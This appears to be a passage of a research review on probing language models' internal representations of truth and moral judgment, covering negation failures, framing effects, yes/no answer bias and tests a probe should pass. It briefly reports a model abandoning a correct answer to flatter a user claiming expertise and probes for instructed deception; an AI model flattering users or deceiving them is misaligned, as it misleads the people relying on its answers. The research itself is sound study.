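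Long and colleagues also compared the average activity of sparse autoencoder features. In Llama, the truthful and deceptive prompts diverged most at about layers 10 to 16, while the truthful and neutral prompts stayed close together. This shows that the model represents the instruction, but because the averages combine true and false statements, they cannot show whether the instruction reverses the difference between them. Even an instruction that calls for an honest answer can alter a probe's direction, as Poulis and colleagues found when they asked the model whether a statement was correct.

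A transfer test is more informative because the probe's sign stays fixed. Ying and colleagues put a request to pretend to be a dishonest person before true and false statements. They labelled the true statements as lies because the user expected false ones. With these labels, a probe that tracked literal truth would have an AUROC of 0, and one that tracked the expected answer would have an AUROC of 1. The probes they trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither consistently.

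In the reverse test, a probe trained on the "dishonest person" data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, meaning it tended to rank false statements above true ones. This result would be expected if the hidden states still represented literal truth under the pretence, because the training labels had swapped true and false. The low score is therefore not clear evidence that the probe failed to transfer.

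A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each of them, which required ranking true statements higher in ordinary text and false ones higher under the pretence. Its direction is general in that it fits all the labels, but those labels mark which statements suit the context, not which are literally true.

### Different kinds of truth

The same experiments compared five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds, and ethical conduct. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a probe trained on any one kind transferred well to the others. A direction learned from facts could also rank "I told the jury the correct information" above an account of misconduct. The model may have a shared representation of good verdicts, or the factual and ethical labels may both match some other quality, such as what people normally say and do.

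Ying and colleagues argue that general and specific directions coexist. They removed the directions that worked for every kind of statement, then those shared by only some kinds, and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes still classified their own kind of statement accurately but were near chance on the others. A shared direction may therefore exist even when probes transfer poorly between kinds of statement, and there may be other directions even when they transfer well.

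Flattery was harder to detect than any of these kinds. In one dataset, the model abandons its original answer to a science question after a user who claims expertise prefers another. Probes trained on the four non-ethical kinds of truth detected this with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version of the 70B model, but only 0.62 in the chat version. Post-training seems to have made the model represent giving in to a user less like ordinary falsehood.

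### Context that ought to change the score

A truth probe that ignored all context would also be faulty, because earlier sentences can be evidence. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) placed premises before a claim and measured how the probe's score for the claim changed. Some premises supported the claim, some contradicted it, and the controls were unrelated premises and premises made of random characters.

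In Llama-2-7B, a logistic probe trained on school science questions without premises gave claims an average probability of 0.50 when they stood alone. Supporting premises raised this to 0.78, and contradicting ones lowered it to 0.24. The probe therefore responded to evidence despite being trained without it, but on average, unrelated or random premises moved the scores about as far as relevant ones did. Training with premises roughly halved these errors.

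A probe trained without premises also responded to a premise's content and ignored its denial. Some of the claims describe a picture that the model cannot see. If the prompt states that "Four children are playing in some water" correctly describes the picture, the claim that the children are wet becomes more likely. If the prompt states that the description is incorrect, this support should disappear. The probe gave supported claims an average score of 0.67 after an affirmed premise and 0.71 after a denied one.

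Schouten and colleagues point out that a model might sensibly ignore a denial if it relied on its own belief about the premise. That explanation is less convincing for a picture the model has never seen, since it has little basis for a belief about it. With affirmed premises in training, the figures became 0.90 and 0.81, in the right order but still much too close.

Moving the hidden states of affirmed premises in Llama-2-13B towards the "false" end of the probe's direction lowered the probability of claims that followed from those premises by up to about ten percentage points. The direction therefore plays some part in how the model's judgment of one sentence affects its judgment of the next, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the evidence.

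### One event in three tellings

Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz ran the clearest experiment on moral framing inside a model in *Decoded but Unused* (2026). They wrote sympathetic, condemning and abstract versions of each of 100 dilemmas from the worlds of *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*. They measured a model's verdict as the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", where a logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token. They compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-3-4B.

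| Measurement | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe accuracy, sympathetic or condemning | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Average shift towards "Yes" in the sympathetic version | +0.04 | +12.18 |
| Dilemmas that shifted towards "Yes" | 51% | 83% |
| Cosine between telling and verdict at layer 25 | 0.04 | 0.31 |

A probe could distinguish the condemning versions from the sympathetic ones in both models, but the framing changed the answer only in the tuned one. The tuned model's average score was −12 for the condemning versions, a firm "No", and +0.10 for the sympathetic ones, almost exactly undecided.

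The last row compares the telling direction, which is the average difference between the hidden states of sympathetic and condemning versions, with the verdict direction, which raises "Yes" over "No" in the model's final step. The two are nearly perpendicular in the base model and about 72° apart in the tuned one. Even in the tuned model, only about a tenth of the telling direction's squared length lies along the verdict direction, so a probe for the telling mostly measures something other than the verdict.

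Konrad and colleagues used interventions to confirm that the tuned model uses the framing when it answers. Copying the hidden state at layer 20 from the condemning version into the sympathetic one reproduced 89% of the difference in the answer, and copying in the other direction reproduced 52%. Replacing the output of ten attention heads with its average reduced the shift from 12.18 to 5.04, while replacing the output of ten random heads in the same way had almost no effect.

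They conclude that instruction tuning changes how the model uses its representation of the telling, not whether it has one. But the base model's answers moved so little that it may not have been answering the moral question at all. In *Represented but misread*, for example, the two base models whose answers were less accurate than their probes answered "False" to almost every statement. It would help to check whether the base model's "Yes" and "No" scores distinguish an obvious rescue from an obvious murder.

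The shift seen in the tuned Gemma-3-4B appeared in all ten tuned models tested, from three families, with averages between +3.60 and +17.75. Loaded vocabulary cannot explain all of the shift, which still averaged +10.78 in ten dilemmas whose versions matched in style, length and emotional vocabulary.

The different versions of a dilemma do not always describe the same act. In one dilemma, a servant dies holding a door shut so that others can escape. In the sympathetic version, he does not hesitate. In the condemning version, he does not understand what the others want from him and could not have refused, and they leave him to die. A careful reader could answer "Yes" to the first version, judging the servant, and "No" to the second, judging the people who used him, without being swayed by tone.

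Some of the 12 points may therefore be a proper response to different facts. The dilemmas that moved the other way also suggest that the model takes the act into account. In 15 of the 17 dilemmas where the sympathetic version did not help, a wrongdoer tells the story in the first person. Without these 15, the average shift rises to +15.22.

The labels "sympathetic" and "condemning" describe how someone told a story, so a probe trained on them would detect the framing rather than the model's judgment of the act. Like the labels "moral" and "neutral", they don't mark the act as right or wrong.

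### Rules and consequences

A question's wording can also set the standard for judging an act. *Rule vs. Consequence* (Shi, 2026) varies this standard independently of the verdict. Half the questions begin "Given the social rule that" and state a norm, and the other half ask the model to consider the outcomes for those involved. For each type of question, the act is acceptable in half the examples and unacceptable in the rest. This design is the moral counterpart of crossing truth with negation, and it lets a researcher fit separate directions for the framing and the verdict.

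In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the framing direction's scores correlated at 0.87 or higher with the framing and hardly at all with the verdict. The verdict direction's scores showed the reverse pattern. The two sets of scores were nearly uncorrelated, which Shi takes as evidence that the model represents framing and verdict separately. However, any two accurate probes would give this result, because the balanced design makes the framing and verdict labels uncorrelated.

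On 32 handwritten examples with new wording, the framing probe's accuracy fell from 100% to 59% (19 correct), a score that random guessing would match or beat about one time in five. A simple keyword list got 75%. Classifiers that counted words and phrases fell to 50% or below, so the probe may have learned slightly more than its training templates, but the sample is too small to be sure.

The directions were less separate in their effects than in their scores. Adding the framing direction to the hidden states of Qwen2.5-7B pushed its answers towards "acceptable" for both framings and both verdicts. Shi suggests that training taught the model to associate rules with permission.

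The verdict direction classified the held-out benchmark examples perfectly, while the model's own answers matched the same labels only 61% of the time. The model may represent the right verdict internally but not give it in its answers, or the probe may rely on a cue in the dataset. Testing the direction on the handwritten pairs in which the rule and the consequences support opposite verdicts would help distinguish these explanations.

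## Is the fault in the probe, its training data or the model?

A probe may fail on negated sentences for three reasons. The training data may not have distinguished core claims from verdicts. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer, or a probe too simple to find what the layer contains. Or the model may have no stable judgment of the whole sentence for any probe to detect. These explanations lead to different predictions.

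| Explanation | The model's own answers on negated sentences | Retraining a linear probe on mixed sentences | Larger models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded training data | Can be correct | Fixes the probe at the same layer | Probes trained on plain sentences can still fail |
| Wrong layer or too simple a probe | Can be correct | Helps little until the layer or type of probe changes | No particular trend |
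| No stable judgment in the model | Wrong, or dependent on wording | Fails at every layer | Fewer failures, if larger models judge better |

Marks and Tegmark's results fit the first row, since balanced training data fixed their probes and a larger model did no better on negated statements about cities. But the layer matters too, since Poulis and colleagues' probes recovered in the middle layers with the same plain training data. This inversion therefore needs both plain training data and a layer where the core claim outweighs the verdict.

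It is harder to tell whether the probe is too simple or the model has not combined "not" with the claim. A more flexible probe could succeed by combining them itself, so its success would not show which explanation is right.

A model's answers are also indirect evidence of what it represents. It might represent the verdict and still answer wrongly, or it might compute the verdict only when a question requires it.

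### When the model's answers are inverted too

*Represented but misread* compares probes with the answers given by six open base models and their post-trained versions. The test uses 748 pairs of negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", with one true and one false statement in each pair. The prompt asks whether a statement is true or false, and the model's score is the log-odds of "True" against "False", averaged over both orders of the options. Linear probes read the activations at the last token of the same prompt, two thirds of the way through the network. The table gives AUROCs, converted from the paper's d′ values.

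| Model | Probe, base model | Answers, base model | Answers, post-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 1.00 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The figures for the Gemma base models are less reliable because those models gave "True" and "False" a combined probability of only 18% to 32%. When the statement came before the question, the AUROC for the Apertus base model's answers fell to 0.07, so a model's answers can invert about as thoroughly as a probe's scores do.

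Apertus and OLMo 2 had learned the geography, since they classified the plain statements almost perfectly. Size doesn't explain the differences either, because the four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.27 to 1.00. The paper suggests that the pretraining data for Qwen3 and OLMo 3 already included text resembling instructions.

The paper concludes that the base models represented the truth of the negated statements and that some of them failed to use it in their answers. The probe results are weaker evidence for the first claim than they look. The paper trained and tested these probes only on negated statements, so, like Haller and colleagues' probes, they could have succeeded by detecting whether the core claim was true and ignoring the negation. A test on a balanced mix of plain and negated statements would have ruled this out. In OLMo 2 and Apertus, a probe trained on plain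 statements was wrong on most of the negated ones, so the truth of the core claim was probably the stronger signal. The base models may have represented the truth of the whole negated statement and failed to use it, or they may never have represented it.

Swapping hidden states between models helps distinguish these possibilities. One experiment ran a base model on a prompt, replaced its hidden states at chosen tokens with those of the fine-tuned version, and measured how much of the gap in d′ between the two models this closed. In OLMo 2, replacing the hidden states at only the statement's tokens at layer 12 closed 82% of the gap, even though every later layer still belonged to the base model. Those later layers could evidently answer correctly when given a better representation of the statement, so the base model's main fault was in how it represented the negated statement.

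In Apertus, by contrast, replacing the statement's tokens closed at most 23% of the gap, while replacing the tokens after the statement closed 96% at layer 10. Its main fault appeared where the model used the statement to prepare an answer. Both patterns remained when the statement came before the question, so they don't depend on the model seeing the question first. A truth probe at the end of the statement could therefore face a different problem in each model, even though the models' answers fail in similar ways.

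The experiment also used hybrid models, which combined the lower layers of the base version with the upper layers of the fine-tuned one. In both models, the improvement remained when the first 8 of the 32 layers came from the base version but disappeared when the first 16 did. The improvement therefore depends on layers 9 to 16, close to where probes recovered in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

Supervised fine-tuning made the answers correct, and the training data for both models contained more than 2,000 requests to judge statements true or false (estimated from a sample for Apertus). This is only a correlation, but a second experiment in the paper tested the effect of training data directly by adding 1,994 correctly labelled examples of human and AI-written German news to OLMo 2's fine-tuning data. The model then recognised the authorship of new news articles almost perfectly, but its AUROC on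 short chat messages was about 0.34. Some cues that mark AI text in news mark human text in chats, and classifiers trained only on word counts from the news also reversed on the chats. Confounded data can therefore cause an inversion in the model itself, so the fault can lie in both the data and the model.

### "They should" and "they should not"

*Represented but misread* could score the answers because the statements have known truth values. *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* had to do without them. It audited 16 models on 14 moral dilemmas, two each from medicine, finance, law, the military, business, education and science. In one, a repairman cannot afford surgery that might prevent his daughter's permanent disability, and he has just finished a job for a store that would be easy to rob. The models had to agree or disagree with a proposal in each of four wordings:

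- He should rob the store.
- He should not rob the store.
- He should save his daughter even if it means he must rob the store.
- He should not save his daughter if it means he must rob the store.

Only the comparison between "should rob" and "should not rob" isolates negation, because the longer wordings also add a goal and a condition. The audit counts a model as endorsing the act if it agrees with an affirmative wording or disagrees with a negated one. The table shows the percentage of endorsements.

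| Wording | Small open models | US commercial models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "should [act]" | 24 | 25 | 37 |
| "should not [act]" | 77 | 34 | 21 |
| "should [goal] even if …" | 31 | 32 | 39 |
| "should not [goal] if …" | 100 | 57 | 44 |

The small open models, which have 1 to 4 billion parameters, agreed with 24% of proposals worded with "should" and 23% of those worded with "should not", so they rejected about three quarters either way. This makes them seem to reverse their judgments when "not" is added, but they may have ignored "not", as a core-claim probe does, or tended to answer "disagree" whatever the proposal was.

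The robbery case is evidence that the small models didn't simply ignore "not". They agreed 52% of the time that the man should rob the store, but never agreed that he should not. If they had ignored "not", they would have agreed about 52% of the time in both cases.

In another dilemma, a soldier has orders to fire on a building that probably shelters both terrorists and civilians. The small models endorsed firing 100% of the time with and without "not". Under the audit's scoring, this means they agreed that the soldier should fire and disagreed that he should not. These answers are consistent, although the audit concludes that the models ignored the negation.

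Human coders also read the explanations in 198 responses, chosen to include more of the negated wordings. The agree-or-disagree measure had counted 102 of the responses as endorsements, but 39 of these did not endorse the act, and in 25 of the 39 the reasoning opposed it. The models had to give their decision before their reasons, and in nearly a third of the small open models' coded responses the two contradicted each other. Endorsement across all the models, estimated from the human labels, was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not", a much smaller shift than the small models' scores suggest.

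Differences between models give some support to the idea that weaker models lack a stable judgment. Models with more parameters tended to be less sensitive to wording, but the relationship was weak, and the smallest models also ran in compressed form on local machines. Turning on step-by-step reasoning in Grok 4.1 reduced the largest difference between any two wordings from 47 percentage points to 20. That measure includes the wordings with goals and conditions, so the improvement can't be attributed to better handling of negation alone.

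### Separating a judgment from the word "yes"

Paired questions can separate a model's view of an act from a habit of giving one answer. Let p₊ be the rate at which a model favours the act when "yes" or "agree" expresses approval, and p₋ the rate when "no" or "disagree" does. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, uses two combinations of these rates:

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

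pull = p₊ − p₋

A positive stance favours the act, and a positive pull favours "yes" or "agree". On the audit's averages, the small open models have a stance of 0.24 + 0.77 − 1 = 0.01 and a pull of 0.24 − 0.77 = −0.53. The US commercial models have a stance of −0.41 and a pull of −0.09, and the Chinese commercial models have a stance of −0.42 and a pull of +0.16. So the commercial models leaned against the acts overall, while the small models showed almost no lean but a strong pull towards "disagree".

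A model that ignored "not" would also have a stance of zero, because it would take away from p₋ whatever it added to p₊. These averages therefore can't distinguish ignoring "not" from a habit of disagreeing. They also combine 14 dilemmas, so a model's firm views on different dilemmas could cancel out.

Huang's experiment separates the pull into the effect of the answer word and the effect of its position. It covers 20 dilemmas and ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations, with about 1.35 million trials. Huang asks the models either whether they approve of a course of action or whether they oppose it, which reverses the question without using "not", and also varies whether "yes" or "no" comes first. The average pull across both orders gives the effect of the answer word, and half the difference between the orders gives the effect of position.

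For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a pull of −0.91 when "yes" came first. Of this, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last. The formula implies a pull of about −0.49 when "no" came first. A test only with "yes" first would have made the model look almost completely inconsistent, although the inconsistency came from these two preferences.

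The words "yes" and "no" also carry meaning, so Huang repeated the test with neutral labels such as A and B, balancing label and order, to measure whether a model preferred to affirm whatever the question proposed. Sonnet 4.5 had almost no such preference (+0.04). GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had a strong one (+0.42), even though its pull in the ordinary yes/no test was only −0.08. With more reasoning, its preference fell to +0.22. Word choice and answer order therefore explain the largest shifts in Huang's data, but some newer models have a bias towards the affirmative answer that the ordinary test does not detect.

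Most of these models still expressed fairly stable views when they didn't have to answer yes or no. Huang had them rate each course of action on differently worded numerical scales, and ratings from equivalent versions typically differed by 0.10 to 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. In another test, models stated their decision in their own words and a second model classified it. The median correlation between these decisions and the ratings was 0.87.

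Format matters most when a model is close to undecided. Huang models the rates as

p₊ = σ((θ + m)/s) and p₋ = σ((θ − m)/s)

where θ is the stance from the ratings, m is the model's susceptibility to the format, and s measures how gradually its answer changes as θ changes. Suppose m and s are both 0.2. At θ = 0, where the model is undecided, the rates are σ(1) = 0.73 and σ(−1) = 0.27, so the format moves the answer by 46 percentage points. At θ = 0.9, they are σ(5.5) = 0.996 and σ(3.5) = 0.971, a difference of less than 3 points. The audit chose dilemmas without obvious answers, which is where one would expect the format to have the most influence.

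For the models Huang tested, inconsistent yes/no answers don't rule out a stable judgment. That may not be true of the audit's small open models. Neither study looked at hidden states, so neither shows whether a moral probe could find such a judgment.

### Does a failed probe show that nothing is represented?

Levinstein and Herrmann argued that their probes were probably not finding representations of truth, because the probes failed on negated statements even after training on the affirmative versions and on other negated statements. They limited this conclusion to the probes and left it to further research whether models have beliefs. They also accepted that more negated training data would probably produce better probes. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* places part of the fault in the models, because its probes transferred to negated statements in more capable models but failed in the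 weakest one. The paper tested only one layer per model, so this result supports a claim about the directions at that layer, not about everything the model represents.

Yetman, who defends the view that language models use representations, argues that a simple probe's success is good evidence that information is available to the model, but its failure is poor evidence that the information is absent. Similarly, if a child can follow the clues in a scavenger hunt, an adult surely can, but we learn little about the adult if the child fails. Only the failure of many different probes would be strong evidence that the information is absent, and even that evidence could be overturned.

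One of Yetman's examples, a small model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, is closely related to negation. Linear probes had trouble classifying discs as black or white, and only more flexible probes succeeded. When later researchers instead labelled each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, linear probes worked. If we code each property as +1 or −1, a disc's colour is the product of its owner and whose turn it is, just as a verdict is the product of core claim and polarity. The model contained the information all along, but the first labels corresponded to a product that it had not represented along a direction.

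Yetman's point that a mere correlate of truth still carries information about it depends on the mix of sentences. Yetman defines the information that one variable carries about another as

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose X is the verdict, Y is the core claim, and half the core claims are true. If every sentence is affirmative, the core claim determines the verdict and carries 1 bit of information about it. If 10% of the sentences are negated, it carries about 0.53 bits. If half are negated, it carries none, because the verdict is equally likely to match the core claim or contradict it. The point therefore holds for ordinary text, where most sentences are affirmative. A balanced mix of affirmative and negated sentences removes the correlation it relies on, so the model would need the polarity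 as well as the core claim to determine the verdict.

Carrying information is also only one of Yetman's conditions for representation. The model must be able to use the information, and the information must help cause the relevant behaviour, which researchers can test by changing the hidden states. In *Represented but misread*, moving the hidden state along the truth direction shifted the answers of fine-tuned OLMo 2 and Apertus more than moving it along control directions did, but it had no clear effect in the base models. This is modest evidence that fine-tuning connected the direction to the answer. The lack of a clear effect in the base models is weaker evidence that they don't use the direction, because, as Yetman notes, a network may have a second route to the same output.

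### Four standards for a belief

Even a representation of truth may fall short of a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out four conditions, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

- **Accuracy:** it is mostly right about settled facts that the model should know.
- **Coherence:** it gives consistent results for a claim, its negation, its paraphrases and its combinations with other claims.
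- **Uniformity:** the same method of reading it works across subjects.
- **Use:** the model draws on it, in the way one would draw on a belief, to decide what to output.

A probe that inverts on negated statements fails on coherence, however accurate it is on plain ones. A probe whose sign has to be reversed whenever a sentence contains "not" would fail on uniformity, by the reasoning Herrmann and Levinstein apply to a similar case. They consider a direction that has to be flipped depending on the subject matter, and count the flip as a different way of decoding the representation. Reversing the sign would have worked well for Vicidomini's probe, but the rule would supply the handling of negation that the probe was supposed to find in the model.

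Coherence isn't enough by itself because, as Herrmann and Levinstein point out, "believed by most Westerners" can behave much like truth when sentences are negated or combined. They therefore want evidence on all four conditions. By this standard, Levinstein and Herrmann's results are evidence against treating those particular probes as measures of belief, but they don't show that the models have no beliefs. Yetman's reply is compatible with this conclusion, because a hidden state can carry information about truth that the model uses without meeting the stricter conditions for belief.

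### When there is no agreed answer key

The accuracy condition is much harder to apply to moral probes. Herrmann and Levinstein limit it to claims whose truth is known and which the model should get right. They exclude "humans have free will" and "Keynesian economics is broadly correct", even though people would like to know what a model believes about them. Most of the audit's dilemmas would also be excluded.

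Researchers could start with moral claims that hardly anyone disputes, such as "It is wrong to torture a child for fun." But the clearest cases tend to contain the most loaded words, so a probe could score well on them just by detecting words such as "torture".

We can test a model's coherence without knowing the right answers. We don't know whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a model should not be confident both that it is and that it isn't. For moral statements, agreeing with both "He should rob the store" and "He should not rob the store" is a clearer inconsistency than rejecting both, since a model could consistently reject both if it considered the act optional. In the audit's human-coded sample, only one of 198 responses called the act permissible but not required, so this view probably explains little of the observed shift.

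A coherent moral probe might still be measuring what the law allows or what most people accept. If a truth probe and a model's answer disagree about Paris, we can look up which is right, but there may be nothing to look up if a moral probe and a model disagree about the repairman. Huang's ratings and free-text decisions offer a different reference, which is the model's own view as expressed in other formats. A probe that matched that view would be measuring the model's judgment, whether or not the judgment was good. If the model is undecided about a dilemma, a probe score near the middle would be correct.

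## How should a probe be tested before it is called a truth probe or a moral probe?

A probe that has passed only the usual test, on new sentences from the training template, could be detecting the verdict, the core claim or a loaded word. The steps below can distinguish these possibilities. No published test of a moral probe appears to include all of the steps.

1. Write sentences that affirm and negate each core claim, using equal numbers of true and false (or acceptable and wrong) core claims.
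2. Add double negations, sentences about prevention and omission, and negations without the word "not".
3. Take the labels of moral sentences from human ratings.
4. Hold out whole verbs and whole constructions for testing.
5. Measure how well a classifier does on the same split if it sees only the words.
6. At every layer, train one probe on affirmative sentences and another on equal numbers of affirmative and negated ones.
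7. Report AUROC and accuracy separately for each kind of sentence.
8. Run a control task, then change the hidden states along the probe's direction and see whether the model's answers change.

### Writing and labelling the sentences

For factual statements, inserting "not" is enough to produce affirmed and negated versions of both true and false claims. Moral test sentences need to include both acts that are wrong to do, such as harming a child, and acts that are wrong to leave undone, such as feeding one's baby.

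| Construction | Harming a child | Feeding one's baby |
|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | She harmed the child (wrong) | She fed her baby (acceptable) |
| "Not" | She did not harm the child (acceptable) | She did not feed her baby (wrong) |
| Double negation | It is not true that she did not harm the child (wrong) | It is not true that she did not feed her baby (acceptable) |
| No "not" | She left the child unharmed (acceptable) | She left her baby unfed (wrong) |
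| Prevention | She stopped him from harming the child (acceptable) | She stopped him from feeding his baby (wrong) |
| Omission | She failed to harm the child (wrong) | She failed to feed her baby (wrong) |

In the first two rows, neither the act nor the presence of "not" predicts the label by itself. In the omission row, both sentences have the same label because "failed to harm" suggests an attempt. A probe that reverses its answer at every negative expression will therefore get that sentence wrong. With only one label, this row has an accuracy but no AUROC.

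The wording of the fourth row matters. "Refrained from harming" and "neglected to feed" would also avoid "not", but "refrained" and "neglected" reveal the label, whereas "left" and "un-" appear under both labels. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* treats prefixes like "un-" as one type of negation and implicit negation, which has no negating word or prefix, as another. A test set should include both types.

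Yoon and colleagues built their benchmark with four grammatical forms of negation, including contractions. They checked that each negated version was grammatical and unambiguous, and that the negation applied to the intended part of the sentence. Moral sentences also need human raters, who should see every construction, because some people will read a double negation as weaker than a plain claim.

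### Splitting the data and counting words

A random split can put "She harmed the boy" in the training set and "She harmed the girl" in the test set, so a probe can score well by relying on the word "harmed". Yoon and colleagues kept all versions of a question on the same side of the split. For a moral probe, every sentence with a form of "harm" should go on the same side, and some constructions should appear only in the test set.

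Reblitz-Richardson describes three further checks for moral probes: holding out words, paraphrasing the test sentences, and separating surface features such as sentence length from the label. He did not run them, arguing that his probe's transfer to held-out constructions made the word and surface-feature checks unnecessary. But similar word meanings could also explain some of that transfer.

The word-only classifier shows whether the split has worked. This classifier has one weight per word, yet it can label every sentence in the first two rows of the table correctly, even though the label depends on the combination of act and "not". The affirmative sentences contain "harmed" and "fed", while the negated ones contain "harm" and "feed", so the classifier can learn a label for each form. Writing "She did harm the child" removes this cue. A classifier that also counts pairs of neighbouring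 words can still memorise "not harm" and "not feed", which is another reason to hold out whole verbs.

*How High Is 0.6?* turns the comparison with a word-only classifier into a formula:

share of headroom = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The share of headroom a probe recovers is (accuracy − floor) / (ceiling − floor), where the floor is the accuracy from wording alone and the ceiling is the best possible accuracy, usually 1. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on number comparisons and tested them on Spanish translations. Accuracy was 0.97 against a floor of 0.49, so the probes recovered 0.48/0.51, or 94%, of the headroom. On "larger than" sentences alone, wording already gives 0.99, so even a perfect probe could improve on it by only 0.01. The formula does not apply when the floor is far below chance, as it can be when labels reverse between training and testing.

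Researchers also need a stricter standard for success than a score above 0.5. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) compares each probe with a null probe trained on shuffled labels. In a condition used to estimate false positives, the difference between the two ranged from −2.62 to 1.65 percentage points, so the paper counts a probe as successful only if it beats the null probe by at least 5 points.

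### A shifted threshold or a wrong direction

A probe should be tested at more than one layer, because it can invert at one layer and work at another. A common method picks the layer where true and false statements lie farthest apart relative to the spread within each group, but Poulis and colleagues found that it picks different layers for different tasks. Researchers who test many layers should choose the best one using sentences that are not in the final test, since the best of 32 useless layers can look good by luck.

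Comparing AUROC with accuracy on the negated sentences shows what kind of failure has occurred. The table assumes equal numbers of each label.

| AUROC | Accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Near 1 | Near 100% | The probe works on these sentences |
| Near 1 | Near 50% | The direction is right but the cut-off is wrong |
| Near 0.5 | Near 50% | The scores say little about the label |
| Near 0 | Near 0% | The direction is reversed |
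| Near 0 | Near 50% | The direction is reversed and the cut-off is wrong |

If a probe scores true negated statements above false ones but its cut-off is in the wrong place, a new cut-off fitted on other negated statements fixes it. A new cut-off can't fix a probe that scores the false ones higher. TTPD also adjusts the cut-off, by letting it depend on whether the statement is negated.

A pooled AUROC does not show this distinction. Suppose a probe scores true affirmative sentences 3 and false affirmative sentences 1, but scores true negated sentences −1 and false negated sentences −3. The AUROC is 1 within each polarity. In the pooled set, true negated sentences score below false affirmative ones, so one in four true-false pairs is in the wrong order and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

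Some scoring rules hide an inversion. Reblitz-Richardson reports either the accuracy of his word-only classifier or one minus that accuracy, whichever is larger. This is sensible for a baseline, since it measures the most that could be predicted from the words alone, but under the same rule a probe with 12% accuracy would be reported as 88% accurate.

### Training to diagnose and training to repair

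A probe trained only on affirmative sentences is useful as a diagnostic, because its behaviour on negated sentences shows whether the core claim or the verdict influences it more at the layer being probed.

Training a linear probe on both affirmative and negated statements tests whether any single direction can separate the labels in both. If the probe succeeds, the hidden state contains information that already reflects the effect of "not".

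The probe may still be tracking something narrower than the truth or moral verdict. It might respond to the word "not" but miss "unfed", or reverse its output once no matter how many negations the sentence contains. Researchers can expose such crude rules with double negations and negations that don't use "not", provided these stay out of the training set. Replacing "not" with "ttt" won't expose them. If researchers later train on these constructions to improve the probe, they need different ones for the test.

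### A worked diagnosis

All the numbers in this example are invented. A team trains a moral probe on affirmative sentences at layer 10 of a model. The team then tests the probe on three kinds of new sentences, with 100 acceptable and 100 wrong sentences of each kind. The AUROCs assume that the scores for the two labels follow bell curves of equal width. The cut-off is midway between the peaks of the two curves.

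| Test sentences | Correct | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 190 of 200 | 95% | 0.99 |
| Negated once | 24 of 200 | 12% | 0.05 |
| Negated twice | 180 of 200 | 90% | 0.97 |
| All | 394 of 600 | 65.7% | 0.70 |

Judging by the bottom row, the probe looks mediocre, with an accuracy of about two thirds. Without the double negations, its accuracy would be 214 out of 400, or 53.5%, and it would look useless. On a set with 90% affirmative and 10% negated sentences, its accuracy would be 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 12% = 86.7%, and it would look good.

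The separate rows show that the probe is wrong on 88% of the singly negated sentences. The AUROC for these sentences is 0.05, which means that the probe usually ranks false sentences above true ones, so the cut-off is not the main problem. A probe that responds to the core claim and ignores negation would produce both this result and the high score on double negations.

A moral probe could be responding to loaded words like "harmed". Researchers could check this with affirmative sentences that have no loaded verbs, such as "She held the child's hand on the hot stove" and "She held the child's hand on the way to school". If accuracy falls to about 50% on pairs like these, the probe probably depends on loaded words. If it stays high, the probe is responding to more of the description of the act.

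The team then retrains the probes at layers 10 and 18 on equal numbers of affirmative and singly negated sentences. It also tests them on sentences like "She left her baby unfed".

| Test sentences | Affirmative training, layer 10 | Mixed training, layer 10 | Mixed training, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| Negated once, with "not" | 12% | 93% | 93% |
| Negated twice | 90% | 11% | 92% |
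| All three kinds | 65.7% | 66.0% | 93.0% |
| Negated without "not" | 14% | 15% | 89% |

At layer 10, retraining hardly changes the pooled accuracy, but the probe learns to reverse the core claim whenever "not" appears. This rule works for one negation but fails for two, and it doesn't apply to "unfed". At layer 18, the same training produces a probe that handles both double negation and "unfed", neither of which it saw in training. If the team had tested only the first two rows, it would have considered both probes repaired.

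If the word-only classifier stayed near 50% accuracy on these sentences and the raters agreed on the labels, the team would have good evidence that the layer 18 probe detects moral verdicts. The team would not yet know whether the model uses that information.

### Control tasks

A flexible probe with enough training data can learn a task by memorising words, even if the model's hidden states contain nothing useful beyond the identity of each word. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed using a control task to measure this. They studied part-of-speech probes on ELMo, an older language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it kept wherever it appeared. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

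Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real tags and 71.2% on the control task's random tags, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5 points. The two probes are about equally accurate on the real task, but the network is far better at memorising, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

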